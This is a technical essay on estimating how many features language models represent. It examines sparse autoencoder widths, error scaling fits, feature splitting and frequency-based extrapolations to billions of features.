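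Totals like these count many features more than once. A feature that one layer writes to the residual stream normally remains there at later layers, and the dictionary for each of those layers needs its own latent for it, so a feature that persists through 20 layers adds 20 to the total. Llama's wider residual-stream dictionaries together have 4.2 million latents. If each latent stood for one feature, they would represent only 131,072 different features if every feature persisted from the first layer to the last, and 4.2 million if none persisted. The other sites and the narrower dictionaries add further duplicates.

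McDougall and colleagues ran into this duplication when they looked for a starting point for their multi-layer dictionaries. They first tried combining latents from single-layer dictionaries, but found that they had picked latents on different layers for more or less the same concept. They fixed this by going through the layers in order and, each time they chose a latent, excluding the most similar latents in later layers.

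A single-layer count, by contrast, misses any feature that is present only in other layers. The figures for Sonnet and GPT-4 each describe one layer, so neither is an estimate for the whole model.

Cross-layer transcoders reduce the double counting, because one latent can account for a feature's contribution at many layers. But they require a lot of compute, because each latent needs a separate output direction for every layer it contributes to. For a fixed number of latents per layer, the number of weights therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

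### Why the ratios are as high as they are

These dictionaries have from seven to perhaps more than a thousand live latents per dimension. Most of that spread reflects how much computing power the trainers used.

Larger models often don't have wider dictionaries, which suggests that researchers didn't set widths by the number of features in the model. McDougall and colleagues used the same range of widths, from 16K to 1 million, for a model with 270 million parameters and for one with 27 billion. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses single-layer transcoders with 163,840 latents each for Qwen3 models of different sizes. That is 80 latents per dimension for a model with 2,048 dimensions and 40 for a model with 4,096.

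Templeton and colleagues explicitly link the width of their Sonnet dictionaries to compute. The compute needed for training grows with the product of the width and the number of training steps. They trained many dictionaries to find the width and number of steps that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget, and used the results to set the number of steps for the 34-million-feature dictionary. As the budget grew, the best width increased slightly faster than the best number of steps, so a larger budget would have favoured a wider dictionary.

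Training large dictionaries is expensive. A dictionary has two weights for each pair of latent and model dimension, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. If Sonnet has 12,000 dimensions, its widest dictionary would have about 800 billion weights. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training a dictionary might cost more than training the model.

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens but lacked the compute to continue until its error stopped improving. For GPT-4, they found that the number of tokens needed to reach that point grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the number of latents requires about 1.6 times as many tokens and roughly triples the total training compute. Google trained million-latent dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B at only three layers. It used 16 billion tokens for each, twice as many as for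 its dictionaries with 131,072 latents.

None of these groups reports having run out of features to find. Bricken and colleagues tried up to 256 latents per neuron, and they found more latents and rarer ones with each increase in width. Even with 34 million latents, Sonnet's dictionary lacked latents for some London boroughs that the model can name.

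## Does the count level off as dictionaries grow?

If a layer represents a fixed number of features, M, then a dictionary with more than M latents should have some to spare. The spare latents might die, or the reconstruction error might stop falling, and the width at which this happened would be an estimate of M. Published error curves for language models do flatten as dictionaries get wider, but a curve that is still falling, only more slowly, gives little information about M.

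### Looking for the right size

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made the first attempt in 2022, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from Conjecture, an AI company then working on interpretability. They began with synthetic activations so that they would know the right answer. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, and built each activation by adding together an average of five of them at random strengths. Some features appeared more often than others.

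They then trained sparse autoencoders of many widths on these activations, using several strengths of sparsity penalty for each width. To score a dictionary, they found the most similar latent direction for each true feature and averaged those similarities. With a suitable penalty, any dictionary with one to eight times as many latents as true features recovered almost all of the features. *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reports successfully replicating this part of the work.

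Nobody can compute that score for a language model, whose true features are unknown. The three researchers therefore looked for signs of the right width that they could observe without knowing the features, and found three in the synthetic data:

- Latents almost never died in dictionaries with 512 latents or fewer. They began to die in wider dictionaries, or when the penalty was too strong.
- In a dictionary that was wide enough, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over a range of penalties and then jumped. A dictionary that was too narrow had no such range, because any extra sparsity cost it accuracy.
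- Dictionaries of the right width closely matched the wider ones, since both had found the true features.

The third sign depends on narrow dictionaries learning mixtures of features, which match wider dictionaries badly, so that the match peaks at the right width. If narrow dictionaries instead learn the most common features accurately, they will match wider dictionaries just as well as a dictionary of the right width does, and there will be no peak.

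The language model had 31 million parameters. The dictionaries had up to 102,400 latents and covered the 1,024 feed-forward neurons of the model's second layer. Here the signs were inconsistent. No latents died, even in the widest dictionary. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents and had a flat region at around 32,000, but it lacked the clear pattern of the synthetic data. Dictionaries of different widths matched poorly, with an average similarity never above about 0.4.

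The researchers inferred from the absence of dead latents that the model might have more than 100,000 features in superposition. That would be about 400 for each of the 256 dimensions of its residual stream, or about 100 per neuron. They called the evidence very weak and listed several other explanations for the mismatch with the synthetic data. They might have stopped training too early, the activations might contain noise, or a feature might correspond to a spread of directions instead of a single one.

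Their loss function also made dead latents less likely in wide dictionaries. It divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, so at the same setting an active latent was penalized a hundredth as much in a dictionary of 102,400 as in one of 1,024. A weak penalty leaves few latents dead, whether or not there are features for them to represent. In a later comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey called this choice silly, strongly suspected that the language-model dictionaries were undertrained, and regretted having given a specific number, because many people had read too much into it.

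In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described a second attempt, from early 2023, on a tiny model with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. This time the plots for the language model looked much more like those for the synthetic data. They very tentatively concluded that the 64-neuron layer they studied represented between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. But of 31 latents in a random sample, they labelled six as polysemantic (responding to unrelated things) or probably so, and one as possibly dead.

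Dead latents are now a poor guide to M. The second loss that Gao and colleagues added revives many of them by training them on the remaining error. A revived latent might represent a new feature or a fragment of an old one.

### A power law plus a constant

Researchers have since concentrated on how the reconstruction error falls with width. Many quantities in machine learning follow a power law, in which each doubling of size reduces the error by the same percentage. Gao and colleagues found that their dictionaries fitted this pattern much better if they added a constant, an amount of error that remains at any width. For GPT-4, they fitted the following formula, in which L is the FVU:

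L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. With 32 active latents, the formula simplifies to L = 1.49n^(−0.163) + 0.199. At 16 million latents, this gives an error of about 0.30, two-thirds of which is the constant. Halving the first term would take a dictionary about 70 times wider. With 128 active latents, the constant is slightly lower, at 0.177, and the first term falls faster, halving when the dictionary is about 23 times wider.

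In the same work, Gao and colleagues also fitted the error against the compute used to train the dictionary and got L = 0.09 + 0.056C^(−0.084), where C is a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The constant in each fit is supposed to be the error that remains at unlimited size, but 0.09 is only about half of 0.177 or 0.199. The number of active latents can't explain the gap, because the first formula's constant is still 0.157 with 512 active latents.

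The compute fit also extrapolates very far. Under this fit, a dictionary trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of 0.146, and halving the reducible part of that error would take almost 4,000 times more compute.

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, always with 32 active latents. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly with width. This may be because larger models represent more features, or only because they have more features active on each token, so that 32 latents cover a smaller share of the active features.

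For an open model, the most useful curve comes from Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured the error of Google's dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, choosing those with about 60 active latents per token, and fitted

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317).

| Latents (n) | Fitted FVU | Part that shrinks with width | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
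| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | within the range of Google's dictionaries |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | within the range |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | widest that Google trained |
| 33,554,432 | 0.197 | 0.011 | extrapolation |

Each doubling of dictionary width removes about 20% of the part of the error that shrinks with width. Going from 16,384 latents to 1 million lowers the error by 0.09, while going from 1 million to 34 million would lower it by another 0.02. Dictionaries with a few tens of millions of latents could still miss a very large number of features, because each of those features could contribute only a tiny amount of variance.

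### Why the curve does not determine M

A simple model of how dictionaries learn shows what can be inferred from such a curve.

1. Rank the features by how much variance each contributes to the activations, and suppose that the i-th contributes c·i^(−1−a), where c and a are positive constants. The contributions then fall steadily down the list, and there are M features in all.
2. Suppose that a dictionary with n latents learns the n largest features perfectly, one per latent. Engels and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a dictionary learns the most common features first.
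3. The variance it misses is the sum of the contributions from feature n + 1 to feature M. Replacing the sum with an integral gives approximately (c/a)(n^(−a) − M^(−a)).
4. Add e, the share of variance that no dictionary of any width would explain.

Writing A for c/a, the error for any n up to M is

FVU(n) = e + A·n^(−a) − A·M^(−a).

This has the same shape as the fitted curve, with a = 0.317 and A = 2.708. The fitted constant, 0.186, equals e − A·M^(−a). The number of features, M, appears only in this constant, so for any M larger than the widest dictionary, we can pick an e that gives exactly the same curve.

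| Total features (M) | Variance that no dictionary explains (e) | FVU at 1 million latents | FVU at 34 million | FVU at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.202 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 100 million | 0.194 | 0.219 | 0.197 | 0.194 |
| 1 billion | 0.190 | 0.219 | 0.197 | 0.190 |
| Unlimited | 0.186 | 0.219 | 0.197 | 0.190 |

The four rows agree at every width up to 10 million latents, so measuring the existing dictionaries more precisely wouldn't help choose between them. Totals of 100 million and 1 billion features differ by only 0.004 in the variance that dictionaries could eventually explain, and the fitted constant compensates for the difference.

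An independent measurement of e would settle the matter in principle, but it would have to be extraordinarily precise. If e were 0.190, M would be about 850 million. If e were 0.195, M would be about 66 million. (What makes up this unexplained variance is a separate question, and nobody can yet measure it to three decimal places.)

The other way to find M is to widen the dictionary until the curve goes flat, but the flattening would also be hard to see. If M were 100 million, the last doubling before the curve flattened would lower the FVU by about 0.002, and the next would not lower it at all. Small changes in method have larger effects. When Engels and colleagues kept the latent directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latent values, the FVU fell by 3 to 5%. Even if that is a percentage of the FVU rather than a drop in percentage points, it comes to at least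 0.006.

Under the simple model's assumptions, the curve does give a lower bound. The error was still falling at 1 million latents, so the layer must represent more than a million features, or over 290 for each of its 3,584 dimensions. This bound assumes that each latent learns a different feature. If only one latent in ten captured something new, the error would be A(n/10)^(−a) plus a constant, which has the same shape with a different A, and the lower bound would fall to about 100,000. Even if that share declined as dictionaries widened, the error would still follow a power law, but with a smaller exponent. Features that lie along curves or surfaces could have a similar effect, because a dictionary can keep adding latents to cover the same feature.

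Width alone should also bring some improvement. Gao and colleagues note that comparing errors across widths isn't quite fair, because a wider dictionary has a looser information bottleneck. Identifying one latent among a million takes six more bits than identifying one among 16,384. With 60 latents active, the wider dictionary can use up to 360 more bits to describe each activation, even if the model has no more features to find.

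### How stable is the constant?

The fitted constant and exponent used so far are also uncertain, and errors in one compensate for errors in the other. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fits scaling curves layer by layer and leaves out the constant at this stage. All layers share two widths, and only six layers have three or more. Two points can't determine a scale, an exponent and a constant. The paper notes that when there really is a constant, leaving it out makes the fitted exponent too small.

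The Gemma curve shows how large this effect can be. A plain power law through its values at 16,384 and 1 million latents has an exponent of 0.084 instead of 0.317. The two curves are only 0.011 apart at 131,072 latents, but 0.033 apart by 34 million. The plain power law also continues towards zero, which would mean a wide enough dictionary could explain everything.

Adding wider dictionaries can also change the constant a great deal. Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives errors for eight dictionaries trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. These errors aren't divided by the variance, so they can exceed 1. A power law plus a constant has three unknowns, so it can be calculated from three errors. The widths 1,536, 6,144 and 24,576 give a constant of 1.02 and an exponent of 0.49, while 6,144, 24,576 and 98,304 give a constant of 0.83 and an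 exponent of 0.34.

The first curve predicts an error of 1.18 at 98,304 latents, but the measured error was 1.14. This 3% difference was enough to move the constant by almost a fifth. The number of active latents probably explains little of the shift, since it varied only between about 40 and 44 across these four dictionaries, but differences in how fully each dictionary was trained might explain some of it. This rough calculation uses very few points, but it suggests that a constant given to three decimal places is much less certain than it looks.

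### New latents and finer versions of old ones

Since the error curve can't show how many latents are new, Bussmann and Leask compared the latents themselves. For each latent in a wider dictionary, they found the most similar latent in a narrower one, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their directions. Some latents had almost exact counterparts, such as one that responds to the word "with", which had a match at 0.99. Another, which responds to "make sure", had no counterpart. Its closest match, at 0.35, was a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note".

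They then added latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, one at a time, and checked whether the error fell.

| Best match in the narrower dictionary | Latents | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding a latent with a close match usually raised the error because the narrower dictionary already accounted for that part of the activation. Bussmann and Leask call these latents "reconstruction features" and those without a close match "novel features". Adding all 657 novel features lowered the narrower dictionary's error by almost 10%. Replacing old latents with their close matches usually raised the error slightly but reduced the number of active latents. This is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one and fewer of them are needed on any given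 token.

By this test, 657 of the latents in the wider dictionary (43%) were new, although Bussmann and Leask's summary gives a general figure of about 35%. The wider dictionary had 768 more latents than the narrower one, so most of the growth was in new directions rather than in splitting.

The same seems to hold at larger widths. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768 latents and worked upwards through the wider dictionaries, adding every latent whose similarity to all those already collected was below 0.7. The collection reached 1,425 latents after the dictionary of 1,536. They later report a total of 10,485, which they compare with the dictionary of 12,288, and one of about 40,200 from the dictionaries up to 49,152. The number of distinct directions thus grew almost in proportion to the width, with no sign of levelling off, and reached about 52 for each of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions.

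This count probably includes many finer versions of old latents. In a discussion of the work, Bussmann and Leask described a single latent for days of the week in the 768-latent dictionary. In the 49,152-latent dictionary, it had split into latents for individual days, and the original direction was close to their average. If a broad latent is the average of m latents at right angles to each other, its similarity to each of them is 1/√m, which is 0.58 for three latents and 0.38 for seven. All seven days would therefore count as new under the test. Real latents for related concepts usually point in somewhat similar directions, which raises these figures, but the figure for seven latents would still be below 0.7 if their similarity to each other was less than about 0.4.

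The procedure can also count near-copies, because it compares each latent only with those already collected and not with others from the same dictionary. Two almost identical latents from one dictionary can therefore both be counted. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that the threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary. They found similar results with two dictionaries for Pythia 410M, another small model, but didn't test larger models.

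The combined dictionaries reconstructed activations well, and the one with about 40,200 latents had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. However, the combined dictionaries also used many more latents at once, which would lower the error anyway. The one with 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 in the ordinary dictionary with 12,288.

### A count that does level off

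One method has produced a count that stays the same as the allowance grows, but it counts parts of the model's weights instead of directions in its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. They wrote each of its 24 weight matrices (not counting those that encode tokens and produce the final predictions) as a sum of rank-one matrices. Each rank-one matrix reads the activation along one direction and writes its output along another.

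A second network estimates which pieces the model needs on each token. It is trained to mark as few as possible, but the model's output should stay nearly the same when the unmarked pieces are switched off in many combinations. Some combinations are random, and others are chosen to damage the output as much as possible.

This test discourages splitting. Suppose the method divided one mechanism into many near-copies, each for slightly different inputs, and marked only one as needed at a time. A sparse autoencoder can do this without penalty because its unused latents stay at zero. But this test would leave many of the copies marked as unneeded switched on together, and their combined output would be far too large.

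Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method from about 19,000 to 156,000 pieces, or half to four times as many as they allowed in their main decomposition. The number of live pieces, those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. When they trained transcoders on the same model with dictionary sizes of roughly 4,000 and 32,000, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. They report the same contrast in every model they have decomposed, including toy models whose true mechanisms they knew.

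This is good evidence that a count can level off when the training objective penalises splitting, and it makes it less likely that dictionaries grow steadily because they keep discovering new features. The number itself is harder to interpret, because the main decomposition had 9,972 live pieces under a different definition of "live", which counts any piece whose average importance exceeds one in a million.

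The count isn't an estimate of M either. It covers the whole model and averages about 280 pieces per matrix. Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so with ordinary linear algebra, 18,432 rank-one pieces would be enough to write all 24 exactly, and that is well over twice the number of live ones. One piece can handle many features; if each handled only one, the model would have little need for superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces that together make the model attend to the preceding token, and these were active on 97% and almost 100% of tokens, whatever the text was about. The decomposition also leaves out the matrix that gives each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary its starting vector, so features that enter the residual stream there don't need a piece of their own.

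Some mechanisms may also be missing. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its original training, compared with 82% when all the pieces were switched on. Rare mechanisms are the most likely to be missing, because they contribute little to the average loss and the live count excludes any piece active less than once in a million tokens.

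## What do concept frequencies say about the features still missing?

The widening experiments compared dictionaries with one another. Another approach is to list things a model evidently knows and check whether a dictionary has a latent for each. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a dictionary is much more likely to have latents for concepts that are common in text. This pattern can be used to estimate roughly how wide a dictionary would have to be to cover rarer concepts. Round-number assumptions give about 10 billion live latents, but more or less favourable assumptions give anywhere from tens of millions to trillions.

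### Looking for concepts by name

Templeton and colleagues looked for each concept in three steps.

1. They gave Sonnet a short phrase that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most strongly active latents and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to.
3. A person read the five explanations and judged whether any of them singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent.

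An explanation like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count. It would barely count if "such as" were changed to "especially", but most cases were clearer.

The test can err in both directions. Up to 300 latents are active on a typical token, so the test would miss a latent for Feynman that ranked sixth. It also counts a latent for one narrow aspect of a concept as a success, even if the dictionary has no latent for the concept as a whole.

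The researchers tested several families of concepts, including London's boroughs. Sonnet can list all the boroughs when asked, and can name tens of individual streets in many of them. In the dictionary with 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32. They concluded that the model probably has many more features than the dictionary, and that larger dictionaries might extract them.

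### How the odds depend on frequency

To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose both common and rare concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. To measure a concept's frequency, they searched a sample of text resembling the dictionaries' training text for the word with a space on either side. This method overcounts some concepts, such as lead, because the word "lead" usually doesn't refer to the metal.

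Almost every element that the text frequently mentions had a latent, and elements that it rarely or never mentions had none. The other three categories showed the same pattern, with thresholds at similar frequencies. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

In all three Sonnet dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents. For these dictionaries, 1/N is about once per 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by N, the three curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent roughly coincided. The shared curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, rising from near zero for rare concepts to near one for common ones.

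All three dictionaries were trained on the same layer of the same model, so the latents that appeared only in the wider ones can't have come from Sonnet learning more. Over this range, the threshold reflects a limit of the dictionaries. The cause is less clear for concepts too rare for any of the three. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a concept rare in one was also rare in the other. Sonnet may never have formed a feature for it, or the dictionary may have had too few examples to learn the feature. Training a dictionary on text that mentions London's boroughs unusually often would help distinguish these explanations.

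### Why the threshold might be near 1/N

Templeton and colleagues speculated that the pattern may be connected to Zipf's law, which holds roughly for words and many other things. Under this law, the item ranked r by frequency is about 1/r times as common as the top item. If c is the frequency of the most common concept, the frequency of the r-th is

f = c/r.

If a dictionary gave one latent to each of the N most common concepts, the rarest concept it covered would have a frequency of c/N, where c is the frequency of the most common concept. The measured threshold would match this if c were slightly below 1, meaning that the most common concept appears on almost every token.

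Another explanation requires no law about concepts. If a dictionary divides the text among its N latents so that each covers about the same amount, topics receive latents in proportion to their frequency, and a concept gets its own latent when its frequency reaches roughly 1/N.

In the Sonnet study, a single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. This roughly matched the growth in the total number of live latents, which rose to 2.7 times and then 11 times its original value. The researchers picked this example to illustrate feature splitting, so it may not be typical. If it is, the 1/N rule describes how a dictionary's latents are divided among concepts, and it would hold for a while no matter how many features the model has.

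### Extrapolating to rarer concepts

If the threshold stays near 1/N, a dictionary needs ten times as many live latents to include a concept that is ten times rarer. For example, Templeton and colleagues would expect to need on the order of a billion live latents for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

To turn this into a total, we also need to know how rare a concept can be before the model fails to learn it. Suppose that a model trains on T tokens and needs to see a concept m times. The rarest concept it learns then has a frequency of m/T, and setting this equal to 1/N gives

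N = T/m.

Anthropic has not published the size of Sonnet's training set, so this estimate uses a round figure of 10 trillion tokens. If a concept must appear 1,000 times for the model to learn it, the rarest learned concept appears once in 10 billion tokens. Isolating it takes a dictionary with about 10 billion live latents, roughly 850 times as many as the widest Sonnet dictionary has.

The figure of 1,000 appearances is a guess. Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiments suggest that learning declines gradually as appearances become fewer, with no sharp cutoff at 1,000.

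The exponent in the threshold rule also matters. If concept frequencies fell as r^(−0.8) instead of 1/r, and the dictionary learned the most common concepts first, the threshold would fall as N^(−0.8). It would then have dropped 7-fold instead of 11-fold between the narrowest and widest Sonnet dictionaries. The study may not rule this out, because the three curves overlap only approximately. The table rows that change the exponent start from the widest Sonnet dictionary, with a threshold of exactly 1/N.

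| Assumption changed | Live latents needed |
|---|---|
| None (1,000 appearances, 10 trillion tokens, threshold 1/N) | 10 billion |
| 100 appearances are enough | 100 billion |
| 10,000 appearances are necessary | 1 billion |
| 1 trillion training tokens | 1 billion |
| 30 trillion training tokens | 30 billion |
| Threshold is half of 1/N | 5 billion |
| Threshold falls as N^(−1.2) | 3 billion |
| Threshold falls as N^(−0.8) | 54 billion |
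| 10,000 appearances, 1 trillion tokens, N^(−1.2) | 70 million |
| 100 appearances, 30 trillion tokens, N^(−0.8) | 3.8 trillion |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 50,000, although none of the individual assumptions looks absurd.

These are also numbers of latents, and the number of features could be much smaller. Suppose that dictionaries do divide the text evenly among their latents, and that the most common concept appears on one token in a hundred (c = 0.01). Under Zipf's law, only about 100 million concepts would then appear at least once in 10 billion tokens. Isolating the rarest of them would still take 10 billion live latents, because most latents would represent finer versions of common concepts.

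The formula also fails to account for model size. It gives the same 10 billion features for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one a hundred times larger, if both were trained on the same text. The earlier storage calculation gave the smaller model room for about a billion features across all its layers. At log₂ M bits per feature and 3.6 bits per parameter, 10 billion features would require more than 90 billion parameters. Unless features need much less storage than that calculation assumed, a small model must either fail to represent many of the rarer concepts or represent them without giving each its own feature.

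Checking the extrapolation directly would take an enormous amount of compute. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, its training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. On that basis, 850 times as many latents would need 850 times as much data and about 700,000 times as much compute. The slower growth in data that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4 would reduce the compute multiple to about 70,000. Both compute estimates assume that the same share of latents stays alive.

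### What researchers have guessed

Templeton and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that they had no estimate of the total number of features, and questioned whether finding them all was the right way to frame the problem. They nevertheless thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. The evidence in their study is the missing boroughs and the appearance of rarer concepts as the dictionaries grew, rather than a formula. They also expected that extracting every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. Anthropic repeated both points in its public summary, describing the features found so far as a small subset of the concepts the model had learned.

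According to Deccan Herald's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, Chris Olah, who led the team, said in an interview that month that the largest models probably contain billions of features, compared with the roughly 10 million his team had found. The article gives no calculation for this figure. The estimate is at least compatible with the 1/N rule, under which billions of live latents would correspond to a threshold of one appearance in billions of tokens.

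Two weeks after the Sonnet study, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (Wu et al., 2024) gave a wider range, suggesting that fully mapping the concepts in the most advanced models might take billions or trillions of features. It also reported that running GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by a 16-million-latent dictionary reduced its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. A loss that large is good evidence that the dictionary misses things the model uses, but it doesn't determine how many, since a few badly reconstructed features could do as much damage as many missing ones.

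In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, but he did not show how he derived that figure. He compared it with the 30 million features found in Sonnet, a count that must include dead latents. If "small" means a few billion parameters, a billion features would be close to the limit from the storage calculation.

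Online commenters who assumed Sonnet was about the size of Llama 70B made lower guesses. One calculation squared the model's width (about 8,200 dimensions), on the assumption that a network can store a number of things proportional to its width squared, and gave 67 million. Another divided 70 billion parameters by the width, because each latent needs a direction vector of that length, and gave 8.5 million. A third assumed that the model memorises 6 billion bits and that each feature accounts for 12 of them, which gives 500 million.

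The inputs to these calculations are as uncertain as those in the frequency extrapolation. For example, 6 billion bits is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the same method would give 21 billion features instead of 500 million. The higher figure isn't necessarily better, because the commenters were considering only pure memorisation, which may take up a small part of a model's capacity.

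### Concepts built from parts

The guesses and the extrapolation both assume that if a concept has no latent, the dictionary missed a feature. The model might instead represent the concept as a combination of features already in the dictionary, a possibility Templeton and colleagues raised themselves. For example, a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

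Five independent yes-or-no features have 32 possible combinations, so a model could in principle use five features to tell London's 32 boroughs apart. Being able to name all 32 therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate feature for each one.

Wider dictionaries contain latents for rarer concepts, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the training loss would produce such latents even if the model represented only the parts of those concepts. The training loss for the Sonnet dictionaries penalizes the sum of the latent values, each scaled by the length of its latent's direction. Suppose the model represents New York City as the sum of two features at right angles, each with strength 1.

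1. If the dictionary uses one latent for each part, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.
2. If it has a separate latent for the combination, that latent points along the sum. By Pythagoras, the sum has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41.

Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second reduces the penalty by 29% each time the city appears. The total reduction is proportional to how often the combination occurs, so a dictionary with spare latents would tend to add common combinations first and rarer ones as it grew. Templeton and colleagues observed the same pattern, so the results of the frequency study don't show whether a model has a direction for each concept or builds many of its concepts out of parts.

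Sonnet's ability to name streets in the boroughs counts somewhat against the idea that it uses only general-purpose parts. Nobody can work out the street names of Hackney from facts such as "north of the river" and "inner London", so Sonnet has to store them somewhere, along with a way of retrieving them when the text is about Hackney. This doesn't require a Hackney direction in the middle layer, because a later layer could detect the right combination of parts and produce the street names directly. The knowledge specific to Hackney would then be in the weights. The missing borough features could also be in other layers, which the dictionaries did not cover.

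Researchers could test this for a single borough, such as Hackney. They would take activations from many texts about Hackney, subtract everything that the latents for its general properties account for, and check whether the remainders point in a consistent direction. If so, they could delete that component and see whether the model can still name Hackney's streets. A consistent remainder that the model needs for this would be good evidence of a missing feature. Without one, the borough would add nothing to M at that layer, however easily the model could name it.

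The effect on the total could be large. Suppose Sonnet has separate directions only for concepts that appear at least once in 100 million tokens, and represents rarer ones by combining existing features. Under Zipf's law with c = 1, M would then be about 100 million. Dictionaries could keep finding latents for rarer combinations well beyond that number, and extrapolating from them would still give an estimate of 10 billion.

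### A count that gives rare features little weight

Most of the 10 billion latents in the extrapolation would represent concepts that almost never come up. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses frequencies in the opposite way, calculating an effective number of features to which rare ones contribute little.

They run a sparse autoencoder over a sample of activations and add up each latent's values. Dividing by the total for all latents gives each latent's share of the activity, pᵢ. The effective number of features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares:

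F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with i running over all latents.

If four latents each have a quarter of the activity, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is 1.18. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons in the layer and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition.

Their tests on small networks gave sensible results. They trained 100 toy networks to store 20 features in five neurons, and then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. The effective feature counts from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' own weights. Small transformers trained to reverse or sort short sequences had about 12 and 10 effective features, respectively. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions in these networks, performance collapsed before the count rose above one feature per dimension. This is a useful check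 that the measure doesn't find superposition everywhere. The networks probably didn't use superposition because the features in these tasks are active on most inputs, so features that shared dimensions would often interfere with each other.

Bereska and colleagues also tried dictionaries of increasing width on a network with 64 hidden neurons, trained to tell whether the number of ones in a group of four bits was odd or even. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the effective count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing at every width they tried, which they attribute to feature splitting. Whether the count levels off therefore depends on the penalty, which the researcher chooses. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

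They studied one language model, Pythia-70M, a small open model with 512 dimensions, using existing dictionaries of 32,768 latents. On one early feed-forward layer, about 21,000 latents were active at least once, but the effective count was only 5,600, or 11 per dimension. A figure caption in the same paper gives a peak of 10,000 for this layer, or about 20 per dimension, which is hard to reconcile with the 5,600, though both counts are well above 512.

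The measured effective count of 5,600 is also a weak check on Zipf's law. If the shares of 21,000 latents fell exactly as 1/r, the effective count would be about 1,150. An exponent of 0.8 would give about 5,400, much closer to the measurement. The same exponent raised the extrapolation from 10 billion to 54 billion, but the activity of latents in a small model may have little to do with how often concepts occur in text.

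F belongs to a family of measures called Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species. Each has an order, which sets how much weight it gives to rare items. Order 0 counts every item that appears, order 1 is the entropy measure, and order 2 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If activity follows Zipf's law, the choice of order affects the result more than the number of features does.

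| Features, with shares falling as 1/r | Order 0 | Order 1 (F) | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 12 million | 44,000 | 173 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 1.8 million | 339 |

Going from 12 million to 10 billion features multiplies the plain count by more than 800, the entropy measure by about 40, and the order-2 measure by only 2. F is more stable than a count of latents largely because the disputed rare features have little effect on it.

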